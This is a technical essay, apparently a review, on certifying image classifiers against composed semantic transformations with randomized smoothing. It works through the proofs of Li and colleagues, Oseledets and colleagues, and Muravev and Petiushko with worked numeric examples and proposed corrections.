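Their Lemma 2 handles the rescaling. The likelihood ratio for this step depends only on how far the brightness noise is from zero. If the attacker lowers the contrast, k is negative and the noise widens, so extreme brightness values become more common. The worst base classifier is then wrong only at the extremes. If the attacker raises the contrast, the noise narrows, and the worst base classifier is wrong only in a band around zero. Calculating the two cases gives an adjusted top-class probability, written p̃_A:

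- for k ≤ 0, p̃_A = 2Φ(e^k Φ⁻¹((1 + p_A)/2)) − 1;
- for k > 0, p̃_A = 2[1 − Φ(e^k Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A/2))].

With a p_A of 0.95 and k = −0.2, the worst-case errors lie more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. The noise becomes 1.22 times as wide, so the same cutoff is 1.60 standard deviations away. 10.9% of the noise lies beyond it, which gives an adjusted probability of 0.891. With k = 0.2, the errors fill a band that extends 0.063 standard deviations to either side of zero. After the noise narrows, the band extends 0.077 standard deviations to either side and contains 6.1% of the noise, so the adjusted probability is 0.939.

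The shift in the second step leaves the width alone, so the Gaussian rule applies with the new width. This is Lemma 3, which guarantees the label if

√[(k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))²] < ½ [Φ⁻¹(p̃_A) − Φ⁻¹(p̃_B)].

Li and colleagues set p̃_B to 1 − p̃_A, which reduces the right side to Φ⁻¹(p̃_A).

### Checking a whole range at two corners

Lemma 3 certifies a single pair (k, b), but the defender wants to cover every k between −k₀ and k₀ and every b between −b₀ and b₀. With the Gaussian rule, it is enough to check the largest changes. Here, the left side of the condition doesn't always grow as a negative k moves away from zero, because lowering the contrast widens the brightness noise and a given shift b then counts for less.

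Li and colleagues solve this by replacing e^(−k) with the smaller of e^(−k) and 1. The replacement can only increase the left side, so any pair that satisfies the new condition also satisfies the old one. The left side now grows with the absolute values of k and b, while the right side shrinks as k moves away from zero. So if the condition holds at (k₀, b₀) and (−k₀, b₀), it holds throughout the rectangle. The other two corners need no check because the sign of b has no effect.

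For example, the noise could be 0.4 on both parameters and p_A could be 0.95, with a range of ±0.2 for k and ±0.1 for b. These ranges allow contrast factors from 0.82 to 1.22 and brightness shifts of up to 10%.

| Corner (k, b) | Adjusted p_A | Normalized length | Limit | p_A must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 0.1) | 0.891 | 0.56 | 1.23 | 0.806 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.939 | 0.59 | 1.55 | 0.770 |

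Both lengths are well below their limits, so the certificate covers the whole rectangle. The last column gives the value that p_A must exceed for each corner to pass. The low-contrast corner has the higher threshold, so any p_A above 0.806 is enough for this range.

If the parameters added, a p_A above 0.71 would be enough. Most of the difference comes from the two-step method, because each step assumes the worst base classifier for that step, and no single classifier is the worst for both. At the low-contrast corner, integrating the exact worst case numerically lowers the requirement to about 0.73. The closed formula is therefore safe but can fail to certify images that a numerical calculation would certify.

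The p_A required after the adjustment rises steeply as the contrast range widens. Li and colleagues test contrast and brightness changes of ±40% on ImageNet (contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4). With noise of 0.4 on both parameters, certifying brightness changes of ±40% alone requires a p_A above 0.84, and adding the contrast range raises that threshold to 0.9988. At a contrast factor of 0.6, the effective brightness noise is two thirds wider, so errors that were confined to the far tails of the original noise can become much more common.

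### Adding translation and blur

Li and colleagues extend the method to a chain that changes brightness and contrast, then moves the image, then blurs it. Let T be the distance moved, σ_T the standard deviation of the translation noise in each direction, a the squared radius of the added blur and m the mean of the exponential blur noise. The Gaussian part of the attack has the normalized length

L = √[(k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))² + (T/σ_T)²].

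Contrast still changes only the width of the brightness noise, so Lemma 2 gives the same adjusted probability p̃_A as before. The attacker's blur then throws out all copies with too little blur, and the wrong share grows to at most (1 − p̃_A)e^(a/m). The Gaussian shift does the rest. According to their Lemma B.1, the winning label keeps at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p̃_A)e^(a/m)) − L)

of the vote. If the wrong votes could fill all the remaining copies, the bound is zero.

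With p̃_B set to 1 − p̃_A, the upper bound for the runner-up is one minus this expression, so the label holds when the expression exceeds one half. That happens when the quantity inside Φ is positive, or equivalently when 1 − (1 − p̃_A)e^(a/m) is greater than Φ(L). Rearranging gives the condition for the whole chain:

p̃_A > 1 − e^(−a/m) [1 − Φ(L)].

Without blur, the exponential factor is 1 and the condition becomes the Gaussian rule, p̃_A > Φ(L). If blur is the only change, Φ(L) is one half and the condition becomes the exponential rule.

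To certify a range, the defender again replaces e^(−k) with the smaller of e^(−k) and 1, and checks the lowest and highest contrast with every other change at its maximum. The direction of the translation doesn't matter because L depends only on the distance.

For this chain on ImageNet, Li and colleagues use noise of 0.4 for contrast and brightness, 20 pixels for translation and a mean of 5 for the squared blur radius. In a worked example with the same noise, k and b each range over ±0.2, the translation is up to 10 pixels and the squared blur radius is up to 10, which is close to the range in their ImageNet experiment.

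At the low-contrast corner, contrast, brightness and translation each contribute half a standard deviation, so L is √0.75, or 0.87, and 1 − Φ(L) is 0.193. The blur factor is e^(−2), or 0.135. The product of these two values is 0.026, so p̃_A must exceed 0.974. Reversing the adjustment in Lemma 2 gives the requirement p_A > 0.9934. The high-contrast corner needs only 0.981, so the low-contrast corner sets the requirement for the whole chain. With 100,000 noisy copies and an error level of 0.001, certification allows the base classifier to give a different label on only about 580 of them.

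Without the blur, a p_A above 0.888 would be enough. Blur raises this threshold because its largest allowed value is twice the mean of its noise, so only 13.5% of the original copies count toward the worst case.

The requirement also depends on the order in which the proof handles the changes. Li and colleagues rescale the brightness noise before accounting for the blur, but the noises are independent, so the proof works equally well the other way around. Accounting for the blur first gives the intermediate probability

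p₁ = 1 − (1 − p_A)e^(a/m).

Lemma 2 then converts p₁ instead of p_A, and the label holds if the converted value exceeds Φ(L). In the example, p₁ must exceed 0.888, which requires p_A above 0.985 instead of 0.9934. With the same noise and classifier, the certificate therefore tolerates 1.5% wrong votes instead of 0.66%.

Applying the blur step before rescaling never gives a weaker certificate than the reverse order. In the worst case, rescaling multiplies a small share of errors by a larger factor than it does a large one, so the factor is smaller after the blur step has enlarged the share.

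Each added transformation also increases L unless its noise is very wide compared with the allowed change. Three Gaussian parameters, each allowed to change by half a standard deviation, give an L of 0.87, and six give 1.22. Li and colleagues object that combining more than two transformations can produce unrealistic images that even people find hard to recognize, so they test mainly single transformations and pairs.

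### Which orders the formula covers

The formula describes brightness followed by contrast, then translation, then blur. Apart from edge effects and clipping, it holds for any order in which brightness comes before contrast, which is 12 of the 24 possible orders.

In the other 12 orders, contrast comes before brightness. Let B be the brightness shift that the attacker adds after multiplying by e^k. Adding b = e^(−k)B before the multiplication gives the same image. Substituting this b into Lemma 3 cancels the contrast factor and makes the brightness term B/τ, although p̃_A still depends on the contrast factor.

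The corner check covers both cases. The denominator of its brightness term contains the smaller of e^(−k) and 1, so the term is b₀/τ when the attacker lowers the contrast and e^k b₀/τ when the attacker raises it. Both values are at least b₀/τ, the largest term that a shift of up to b₀ after the contrast change can produce. A range that passes the check is therefore certified for brightness shifts of up to b₀, whether they come before or after the contrast change. In the four-part example, the requirement of 0.9934 covers all 24 orders.

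The defender's own noise must follow the form e^k(x + b), with k and b drawn independently from Gaussian distributions, because Lemma 2 assumes that the attack changes only the center of the noise and the width of its brightness part.

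## Certifying rotation or scaling followed by another change

Interpolated rotation has no resolving function, so random angles cannot give a certificate of the kind just described. Li and colleagues instead have the defender rotate the picture by each of a finite list of angles, the grid points, and use pixel noise to certify a small region of pixel changes around each rotated picture. If every other rotation in the range falls inside one of these regions, the label holds for the whole range. The defender adds separate noise for a resolvable second change, such as brightness. Scaling works the same way, with scale factors in place of angles.

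### Grid points and the gaps between them

Let α_1 to α_N be angles spread evenly over the range S. For each α_i, the defender rotates the picture by that angle, makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel value, and takes a vote. By the Gaussian rule, the winning label at α_i holds for every pixel change with an L2 norm smaller than

R_i = (s/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

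where p_A and p_B come from the vote at α_i. The same label has to win at every grid point, and the weakest grid point sets the overall limit R, which is the smallest of the R_i.

The interpolation error M_S is the largest distance between any rotated picture in the range and the nearest grid-point image:

M_S = max over α in S of min over i of ‖φ(x, α) − φ(x, α_i)‖₂.

The label holds for the whole range if M_S < R. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Li and colleagues place 556 grid points 0.036 degrees apart between −10 and 10 degrees, so every rotation in the range is within 0.018 degrees of a grid point. Rotating an image by 0.018 degrees moves a pixel at its edge by about 0.005 pixels.

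Only the proof uses the grid. When the system is running, it adds noise to copies of the one input picture and takes one vote, without rotating anything. The base classifier must therefore be trained to recognize rotated pictures.

Comparing M_S with the smallest R_i on the grid is stricter than necessary. A rotation between two neighboring grid points only has to lie close enough to one of them, so the defender could compare the error in each gap with the smaller R_i at its ends. This check would accept some pictures that the original comparison rejects, for example when the votes are weakest at angles where the picture changes slowly.

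Interpolation error may be too large for a more obvious approach to scaling, which would draw random scale factors, since factors multiply in theory, and use pixel noise to absorb the error. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) examines a related case, in which software scales a picture and then scales it back to its original size. On CIFAR-10, the resulting error was too large for Gaussian smoothing to achieve satisfactory accuracy. The defender cannot reduce this error, because it depends on the picture and the scale factor, but can reduce the distance between neighboring grid-point images by adding grid points.

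The paper also objects that TSS draws no random scale factors and so cannot use a skewed distribution to account for shrinking being harder to handle than enlarging. Li and colleagues space their grid points evenly, but the defender could gain some of the same benefit by placing them closer together at small factors, where a given step in the factor moves pixels further.

### Bounding the interpolation error

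Li and colleagues calculate an upper bound on M_S in two levels, since the distance can't be measured at infinitely many angles. They place n finer points in each gap between grid points, rotate the picture by those angles, and measure its squared pixel distance from the two neighboring grid-point images. They also calculate a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the squared distance can change with the angle and depends on each pixel's distance from the center and the colors along its path. Between two fine points, the squared distance is at most the average of its values at the two ends plus L times the width of the step. They calculate this limit for both grid-point images and keep the smaller one. The largest such value over the range bounds M_S². The fine points need only distance measurements, not votes, and the result doesn't depend on the network. The printed values of L are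 smaller than the proof supports, by a factor of √2 for rotation and 2 for scaling. The main formula is still valid because it multiplies L by the full step width, when half would be enough with a correct L. The appendix version for scaling already uses half the width, so it isn't safe to implement.

Scaling needs extra care near the edges because shrinking a picture leaves a black border. Each pixel near the edge jumps to black at a particular scale factor, which breaks the assumption of gradual change. Li and colleagues therefore bound the distance separately on each side of a jump. A 224 by 224 pixel picture has at most 448 jump points. Rotation avoids these jumps because the system blacks out everything outside the central circle.

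A camera that zooms out fills the border with more of the scene instead of black. One proposed solution is to black out every pixel that could lie in the border at the smallest allowed scale factor. If that factor is 0.7, the classifier receives only the central 49% of the frame, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. For rotation, the circular mask already makes the certificate independent of how the corners were filled.

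### Adding a brightness change

Suppose the attacker rotates the picture by α and then adds b to every pixel value. If α_i is the nearest grid point, the attacked picture is

φ(x, α) + b = φ(x, α_i) + δ + b,

where δ is the pixel difference between the two rotated pictures and has norm at most M_S. The brightness change does not affect δ, because it adds the same amount to both pictures.

The defender now smooths with two kinds of noise at once: pixel noise with standard deviation s and a random brightness shift with standard deviation s_b. Both changes are additive, so the Gaussian rule applies to the normalized length of δ and b together. Every pixel has the same noise level, so the pixel terms add up to ‖δ‖²/s², and the label holds if

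√[‖δ‖²/s² + b²/s_b²] < ½ [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

To cover the whole range, the defender replaces ‖δ‖ with M_S, b with the brightness limit b₀, and the right side with its value at the weakest grid point. Multiplying by s gives the condition that Li and colleagues prove:

R > √[M_S² + (s/s_b)² b₀²].

They state the result as if the defender took the votes on the original picture x, but the proof requires a vote on each rotated picture φ(x, α_i), with both kinds of noise.

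For example, suppose s is 0.5, the lowest p_A on the grid is 0.9, and p_B is 1 − p_A. Then R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. With a brightness limit of 0.2 and brightness noise of 0.2, the values used for rotation with brightness on ImageNet, the brightness term is 0.5, so M_S must be smaller than √(0.64² − 0.5²), or 0.40. If brightness noise is 0.4, the brightness term falls to 0.25 and the limit on M_S rises to 0.59. Without any brightness change, the limit would be 0.64.

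With brightness noise of 0.2, the largest shift equals one standard deviation of the noise, so the vote must exceed 84% at every grid point, no matter how fine the grid is. Doubling the brightness noise lowers this minimum to 69% but makes the copies harder to classify. If M_S is 0.3, the certificate requires a lowest vote of 88% with noise of 0.2 and 78% with noise of 0.4. The wider noise is therefore worth using only if it lowers the vote at the weakest grid point by less than ten percentage points.

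More pixel noise does not reduce the cost of the brightness change. Dividing the condition by s gives

Φ⁻¹(p_A) > √[(M_S/s)² + (b₀/s_b)²],

and s appears only in the first term. Pixel noise covers the gaps in the grid and nothing else.

The CIFAR-10 experiments show how much the bound on M_S matters. For rotations of up to 10 degrees and brightness changes of up to 10%, Li and colleagues use pixel noise of 0.05 and brightness noise of 0.2. With 556 grid points and 2,000 fine points per gap, their bound averages 0.050, and a picture with that bound needs a lowest vote of 87%. With 200 fine points per gap, the average bound rises to 0.131 and the required vote to 99.6%. Both cases use the same grid, so the true M_S is the same. The defender can therefore lower the required vote substantially by measuring more distances, without taking more votes.

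With only 56 grid points and 2,000 fine points per gap, the average bound is 0.322 and the normalized length is about 6.5. Even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies supports a length of only about 3, so a typical picture cannot be certified. Certified accuracy fell from 70.2% with the finest setting to 1.2% with this setting.

### Why brightness needs its own noise

On a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a brightness shift of 0.2 has an L2 norm of about 78. If the defender used pixel noise alone, the R of 0.64 in the example would cover a uniform shift of only 0.0017, which is less than half of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

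The defender could instead include brightness in the grid along with the angle. If the rotation gaps use up 0.40 of the 0.64, the remaining 0.24 covers brightness levels within 0.0006 of a grid point. Covering the range from −0.2 to 0.2 would then take more than 320 brightness levels for each angle in the grid.

Brightness noise adds no grid points. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues report an average certification time of 2,358 seconds per picture for rotation alone and 2,476 seconds for rotation with brightness, an increase of about 5%.

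### Allowing an extra pixel perturbation

The certificate can also cover a small pixel change after the rotation and the brightness shift, such as eight-bit rounding. Let r be the largest L2 norm of this extra change. In the worst case it points in the same direction as the difference between the rotated picture and its grid point, so the two norms add. The condition becomes

R > √[(M_S + r)² + (s/s_b)² b₀²].

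The same allowance must cover both the perturbation and the gaps in the grid. The table continues the example with R = 0.64 and a brightness limit of 0.2.

| Extra perturbation r | Largest M_S with brightness noise 0.2 | Largest M_S with brightness noise 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.44 | No certificate | 0.15 |

The middle row uses the perturbation limit from the experiments by Li and colleagues, which has little effect. The last row uses the typical size of eight-bit rounding error on an ImageNet picture. With brightness noise of 0.2, this error alone exceeds the allowance.

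Covering the worst possible rounding error, 0.76, requires a higher p_A. With brightness noise of 0.4 and a grid fine enough to keep M_S at 0.1, the lowest p_A would have to exceed 0.963. A defender can achieve this for some pictures, but only by accounting for rounding when choosing the grid and the noise.

### A recipe for other chains

Li and colleagues outline how to extend the method to a new chain. The defender first identifies parameters that fully determine the altered picture. If the chain as a whole is not resolvable, the defender separates the resolvable parameters from the rest, draws noise for the resolvable ones, and places grid points over the others. The defender then completes the certificate by bounding the distance between grid-point images. Scaling followed by translation is a useful test of this procedure, but Li and colleagues do not work through it or report certified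 accuracy for it.

Scaling needs a grid, and whole-pixel translation can have its own noise. For each grid factor, the defender scales the picture, adds pixel noise with standard deviation s to each copy, and shifts it by a random distance with standard deviation s_T in each direction. If the attacker may move the scaled picture by up to T pixels, the same derivation as for brightness gives

R > √[M_S² + (s/s_T)² T²].

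With s = 0.5, a lowest p_A of 0.9, translation noise of 30 pixels and shifts of up to 15 pixels, the second term is 0.5², so M_S must stay below 0.59. This is the same limit as for a brightness change of half a standard deviation.

This derivation is valid only if two successive shifts equal one shift by their sum and shifting does not increase the L2 distance between two images. Both conditions hold when pixels that leave one side return on the opposite side. Such a shift only rearranges the pixels, so M_S stays the same, and noise of equal strength at every pixel keeps its distribution. Reflection padding fails both conditions, because it does not preserve sums of shifts and can increase the L2 distance by copying a difference near the edge.

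Real software more often fills the gap with black. The derivation still works for a shrunken picture as long as the attacker's shift pushes only black border pixels off the edge, because black padding and wrapping then produce the same picture. Shrinking a 224 by 224 pixel picture to 80% leaves at least 22 black pixels on each side, so the condition holds for shifts of up to 22 pixels in each direction. At the original size or larger, any shift can push part of the picture out of the frame. The defender's own random shifts can be as large as necessary, because the defender can make them wrap around.

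The attacker's shift must also come after the scaling and be a whole number of pixels. Shifting by 10 pixels and then scaling by 0.85 moves the content by 8.5 pixels, and the half pixel requires interpolation. The shift would then need its own grid of horizontal and vertical positions.

A resolvable second change is not always enough to certify the combination, and contrast is an example. Suppose the attacker rotates the picture and lowers its contrast, and the defender then adds pixel noise followed by random contrast. The pixel noise is wider relative to the picture than it was in the original vote. Because the noise has 150,528 values, its total length hardly varies from copy to copy, so even a tiny change in width is easy to detect. For a p_A of 0.9, the worst base classifier could lose its majority after a contrast change of only about 0.23%.

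The defender can avoid this problem by applying the random contrast first and adding the pixel noise last. The pixel noise then keeps its width, but the random contrast multiplies the difference between the attacked picture and its grid point. The Gaussian rule requires the difference to be fixed, so this order needs a new bound. Brightness and wrapping translation are easier because neither changes the width of the pixel noise or the size of the difference.

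### The cost of two links that need a grid

If a chain contains both rotation and scaling, the defender needs a grid point for every combination of angle and scale factor. With 556 values of each, the grid grows from 556 points to 556², or 309,136. Li and colleagues use at most 10,000 noisy copies per point for such votes. At that maximum, the total rises from 5.6 million classifications per picture to 3.1 billion. Their procedure often stops a vote early, but it still has to run a vote at every grid point before it can issue a certificate, and the error level has to cover all of these votes together.

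Their average time for rotation on ImageNet was 2,358 seconds per picture. If using 556 scale factors multiplied that time by 556, certifying one picture would take about 15 days on the same hardware, and a test set of 500 pictures would take more than 20 years.

The same spacing does not preserve the same M_S, because a picture can lie between two angles and between two scale factors at once, so the two errors can add. If each contributes the same amount, the total may be twice as large. Halving the spacing in both directions would compensate, but would require about 1.2 million grid points.

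The distance bound also takes much longer to compute. With 2,000 fine points in each gap, the CIFAR-10 calculation for rotation requires about 1.1 million transformed pictures and takes 22.5 seconds. Applying the same two-level scheme to both angle and scale would square the number of pictures and take about 290 days for one CIFAR-10 picture. Bounding the angle error and the scale error separately and adding the results would take far less time but give a larger M_S.

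Each additional parameter that needs a grid multiplies the number of grid points. A chain of rotation, scaling and translation by fractions of a pixel has four such parameters, because translation has a horizontal and a vertical one. With 556 values for each, the grid would have about 96 billion points. Wider pixel noise allows a coarser grid, and halving the number of values for each of the four parameters reduces the total by a factor of 16. However, wider noise also makes every noisy copy of the image harder to classify.

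### Are longer chains unrealistic?

Li and colleagues mainly test single changes and pairs, partly because they consider longer chains unrealistic and partly because such chains have too many parameters for the grid.

Their own results count against the first reason. On ImageNet, their smoothed classifier for the chain of brightness, contrast, translation and blur, with moderate limits on each change, correctly labels 61.6% of unaltered pictures and 47.4% under the strongest attack they tried. On ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted photographs, the same classifier's accuracy is 5.0% under the most severe contrast corruption alone. They inspected pictures with the severe brightness and contrast corruptions and note that even people have trouble recognizing them.

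The comparison suggests that the size of the changes matters more than their number, although a classifier's accuracy doesn't directly measure what people can recognize. Many small changes also often occur together in practice. A handheld phone photo may be slightly tilted, off-center, blurred and dark, and still be easy to recognize.

The argument is stronger for ranges that researchers originally chose for single changes, because the corner where every change is at its maximum becomes more extreme with each change added. The defender can correct for this by narrowing the ranges. For example, if every parameter has the same limit in units of its own noise, the defender can go from two parameters to six without increasing the corner's normalized length by dividing each limit by √3, or about 1.7.

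The concern about the number of parameters is justified only for changes that need a grid. Li and colleagues classify only rotation and scaling, of the six changes they study, as needing one. They write that their method could in theory certify all six together. The grid for that chain would have two dimensions rather than six, but the defender would still have to solve the problem of combining contrast with pixel noise.

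## Computing the bound numerically when no formula exists

Li and colleagues derived their conditions by calculating the changed noise by hand, and they give none for gamma with contrast. General Lipschitz, the framework by Oseledets and colleagues, replaces the hand calculation with a numerical one for any resolvable chain with smooth noise. It increases the attack gradually from zero and bounds how fast the vote can shift at each point.

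### From a slope to a certificate

Let w(a) be the probability that the base classifier does not predict the winning label after an attack with parameters a. Without an attack, w is at most 1 − p_A. The smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same as long as w(a) is below one half.

The base classifier's output for a given combined parameter z doesn't depend on how the attack and the noise produced z. As the attack grows, only the density f_a(z) changes. Let η(z) be the rate at which ln f_a(z) changes as the attack moves along its path, so a positive η(z) means that z is becoming more common. The slope of w is the integral of η(z), weighted by f_a(z), over all values of z that lead to a wrong label.

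The defender doesn't know which noise values make the base classifier wrong, so the proof assumes the worst case, where the classifier is wrong on exactly the share w of noise values with the highest η. Adding up η over that share gives the steepest possible slope, D(w, a).

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, used this step for noise added to pixels. An attack shifts additive noise without changing its shape, so D depends only on w. Raising w by dw takes an attack of at least dw/D(w), and integrating this from 1 − p_A to one half gives the certified distance. In general, this distance is exact only for very small attacks, because the worst classifier can change along the path. For some distributions, including the Gaussian, it is exact for larger attacks too.

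In other chains the noise changes shape, so D also depends on the attack. Oseledets and colleagues separate the two influences. Let v(a) be the largest value of D(w, a) over all w, and let p(w) be the largest value of D(w, a)/v(a) over all attacks considered. Then D(w, a) is never more than p(w) · v(a). Dividing the slope by p(w) and integrating along the path from no change to the attack a gives two functions:

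ξ(w) = ∫ dw / p(w) and V(a) = ∫ v along the path.

The paper writes g and ĝ for v and V. Its theorem guarantees the label if

V(a) < ξ(½) − ξ(1 − p_A).

The right side is the margin, which depends on the vote, and the left side is the most of it that the attack can use up. V never decreases along the path, so a certificate for *a* also covers every weaker attack on the path.

The theorem concerns a single curve, so it does not automatically cover a rectangle with *a* at its corner, although a caption in the paper suggests that it does. To certify a rectangle with straight paths from the center, the defender has to check every point on its edge or prove that the corners are the worst case.

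### One additive parameter

For a brightness shift b with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the changed noise is centered at b, and η(z) = (z − b)/s². The highest values of η lie in the upper tail. Integrating over a tail of probability w gives

D(w) = exp(−½ [Φ⁻¹(w)]²) / (s√(2π)).

The slope is steepest at w = ½, where the exponential equals 1, so v = 1/(s√(2π)) and p(w) is the exponential alone. Integrating 1/p gives ξ(w) = Φ⁻¹(w)/√(2π), and V(b) is |b|/(s√(2π)). The factor √(2π) cancels, and since Φ⁻¹(½) is 0, the condition becomes

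|b|/s < Φ⁻¹(p_A),

which is the Gaussian rule with p_B = 1 − p_A. Oseledets and colleagues reach the same result, although their printed formula for the slope lacks the minus sign in the exponent. Without it, the bound would grow without limit as w approaches 0.

With noise of 0.4, the steepest slope is almost exactly 1, so a brightness shift of 0.01 can move at most one percentage point of the vote. At a wrong share of 20%, the limit is 0.7 points. If the defender used the steepest slope everywhere, a p_A of 0.8 would certify shifts of up to 0.30. Taking p(w) into account raises this to 0.34. For a p_A of 0.99, it raises the largest certified shift from 0.49 to 0.93.

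### The two algorithms

The published procedure has one algorithm that estimates slopes and another that integrates them. The defender first lays a grid over the attack parameters and does the following at each point:

1. Draw many values of the smoothing noise and calculate η for each, in the direction from no change to the grid point.
2. Subtract the average of η, which should be zero, and sort the values from highest to lowest.
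3. Add them up in that order and divide by the number of samples. The running total after a share w of the samples estimates D(w, a).
4. Record the largest running total as v(a), and divide all the totals by it to get the shape of the curve.

For each w, p(w) is the largest shape value over all grid points. The second algorithm adds up 1/p to get ξ. It then interpolates v between grid points and averages the result along the straight line to each grid point to get V.

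Oseledets and colleagues calculate η by holding the final picture fixed. If the attack changes slightly, the noise parameter must change in the opposite direction to produce the same picture, and the resolving function determines by how much. The picture's contribution to the density cancels, so η depends only on the chain of transformations and the noise. The defender can therefore build ξ and V once, without running the network, and then needs only a vote for each picture. Building them for ImageNet took 3.4 seconds for gamma and 200 seconds for brightness with translation.

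The paper's algorithms need one correction. The first multiplies each slope by the distance from no change to its grid point, and the second averages these products along the path. They should average the slopes first and then multiply by the distance once. For an additive parameter, the printed version halves V and doubles the certified range. In the brightness example with a p_A of 0.8, this would raise the limit from 0.34 to 0.67, but at 0.67 the winning label's share can fall to 20%.

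Subtracting the average is also unsafe for noise with an abrupt edge. With exponential noise of mean m on the squared blur radius, η is 1/m at every value the changed noise can take, so the subtraction would leave zero, wrongly implying that blur has no effect. Without the subtraction, the slope bound is w/m, and integrating its inverse recovers the exponential rule.

### Gamma correction alone

Before General Lipschitz, Muravev and Petiushko certified gamma correction in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*. The powers of successive gamma corrections multiply, so Muravev and Petiushko draw a random power directly instead of adding noise to its logarithm. They use the Rayleigh distribution, a skewed distribution on the positive numbers, where the probability of exceeding z is e^(−z²/(2σ²)). They choose the scale σ so that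 half of the powers are below 1.

If the attacker applies a power c greater than 1, the worst base classifier is wrong at the largest combined powers. Its wrong share grows from 1 − p_A to (1 − p_A)^(1/c²). If c is less than 1, the right share can fall from p_A to p_A^(1/c²). Setting each expression to one half gives the two limits of the certificate:

√(ln p_A / ln ½) < c < √(ln(1 − p_A) / ln ½).

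When p_A is 0.9, the certified powers range from 0.39 to 1.82. The scale σ does not appear in the formula, so changing it affects the certificate only by changing the vote. Muravev and Petiushko mention the lack of an adjustable width as a reason to look for other distributions.

On a logarithmic scale, Rayleigh noise always has a standard deviation of 0.64. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation in log gamma would certify powers from 0.44 to 2.27 at the same p_A. The Rayleigh certificate therefore covers smaller gamma powers than the Gaussian one, but doesn't extend to powers as large. In experiments on CIFAR-10, where p_A came from actual votes, Rayleigh noise outperformed Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise for small gamma powers.

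Muravev and Petiushko report a certified accuracy of 63% on ImageNet for powers from 0.10 to 2.68. With 1,000 copies and an error level of 0.001, only a unanimous vote can certify that range.

These figures don't account for eight-bit rounding. A second layer of smoothing does. For each random gamma power, it takes a vote over copies of the image with added pixel noise. With 40 powers and 50 noisy copies for each, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 13% for powers from 0.71 to 1.33. Without rounding, it was 81% for the wider range from 0.154 to 2.44.

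The small number of gamma draws explains much of the drop. Even 40 unanimous draws support a p_A of only 0.84, and the method deducts 0.11 for possible errors in the inner vote and in the rounding estimate, leaving 0.73. The range requires 0.71, and a single dissenting draw would lower the value to 0.68. The result is also weaker than a certificate for each picture, because the rounding limit comes from training data and is meant to hold in only 90% of cases.

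### Gamma with contrast

Muravev and Petiushko also prove a theorem for several parameters, but it requires each parameter to multiply separately when two transformations are composed. Contrast alone and gamma alone each meet this requirement, but the two combined do not, because applying the combined transformation twice makes the second gamma power also act on the first contrast factor.

With gamma first and contrast second, an attack (g₁, f₁) followed by noise (g₂, f₂) gives f₂ f₁^g₂ x^(g₁g₂). Writing u for ln g and k for ln f, the combined parameters are

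u = u₁ + u₂ and k = k₂ + e^u₂ k₁.

If the attacker raises contrast by a factor of 1.2 and the noise then squares each pixel value, the attacker's factor becomes 1.44. The noise randomly stretches the attacker's contrast change, so the changed noise is no longer a Gaussian with a shifted center.

The slopes are still simple. If the defender draws u₂ and k₂ from Gaussian distributions with standard deviations s and τ, then

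- η for an increase in log gamma is u₂/s² − k₁ e^u₂ k₂/τ²;
- η for an increase in log contrast is e^u₂ k₂/τ².

For a path that changes both, the defender weights the two expressions by the path's direction and gives the result to the sorting step.

This chain does have a closed-form condition. If the system applies contrast first, the chain is (f x)^g, and the combined log contrast is k₁ + e^(−u₁) k₂. This has the same form as the combination of brightness and contrast in e^k(x + b), with log gamma in place of log contrast and log contrast in place of brightness. The forms match because taking the logarithm of a pixel value turns a gamma change into a multiplication and a contrast change into an addition. The two lemmas by Li and colleagues use only the resolving function and the noise, so they apply unchanged.

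Suppose log gamma ranges over ±0.2 (powers from 0.82 to 1.22) and log contrast over ±0.1 (factors from 0.90 to 1.11), with noise of 0.4 on both. The closed condition requires a p_A above 0.806, as in the earlier example. Integrating D along the straight path to the worst corner lowers the requirement to about 0.73, which matches the exact worst case. Splitting D into two factors should add very little. The numerical method can therefore certify pictures that the closed condition misses, if its numerical errors are kept under control.

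A whole-pixel translation that wraps around can be added to this chain because it doesn't change pixel values, but brightness and blur can't, because neither combines with gamma into a chain of the same form. Clipping matters again because contrast, unlike gamma, can raise pixel values above 1.

### How much of the certificate is proved

The theorem is sound if ξ and V are exact, or if their errors are on the safe side. In practice both are estimates.

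| Step | Support in the paper | What a rigorous version would need |
|---|---|---|
| From slope bounds to a constant label | Proof | Nothing more |
| p_A from the vote | Clopper–Pearson bound | Nothing more |
| D at one grid point | Sample estimate with an approximate error | An upper confidence limit, including the tail |
| v between grid points | Interpolation | A limit on how fast v can change |
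| p over the whole range | Maximum over the grid points | A maximum that also covers the gaps |
| Integrals for ξ and V | Standard error formulas | Sums rounded in the safe direction |

The error level α accounts only for errors in the vote. If the algorithm underestimates a slope, the certified limit can be too high. In the brightness example, estimating the steepest slope from 1,000 noise samples gives a standard error of about 2.4%, so the certified limit of 0.34 would typically be off by about 0.01 in either direction. This small error affects every picture because the defender uses the same two functions for all of them.

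Oseledets and colleagues analyze the sampling error in several ways, including with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the largest gap between a sampled cumulative distribution and the true one. Keeping that gap below 0.01 with a failure probability of 0.001 takes about 38,000 samples, and keeping it below 0.001 takes 3.8 million. They point out that the inequality does not bound the error in the inverse of the distribution, which their algorithm uses to find the top share w. For the inverse, they rely on a normal approximation that is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

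A rigorous version could avoid the inverse. For any threshold q,

D(w, a) ≤ qw + E[max(η − q, 0)],

so a poor choice of q makes the bound looser but never invalid. The defender then needs an upper limit on the expected value. A distribution error of 0.01 is still fairly large for this purpose. In the brightness example, η has a standard deviation of 2.5. Allowing for the error out to four standard deviations adds 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, to a steepest slope of 1. The certified range would shrink by roughly a tenth, and the values beyond four standard deviations would need a separate limit from the known formula for the noise.

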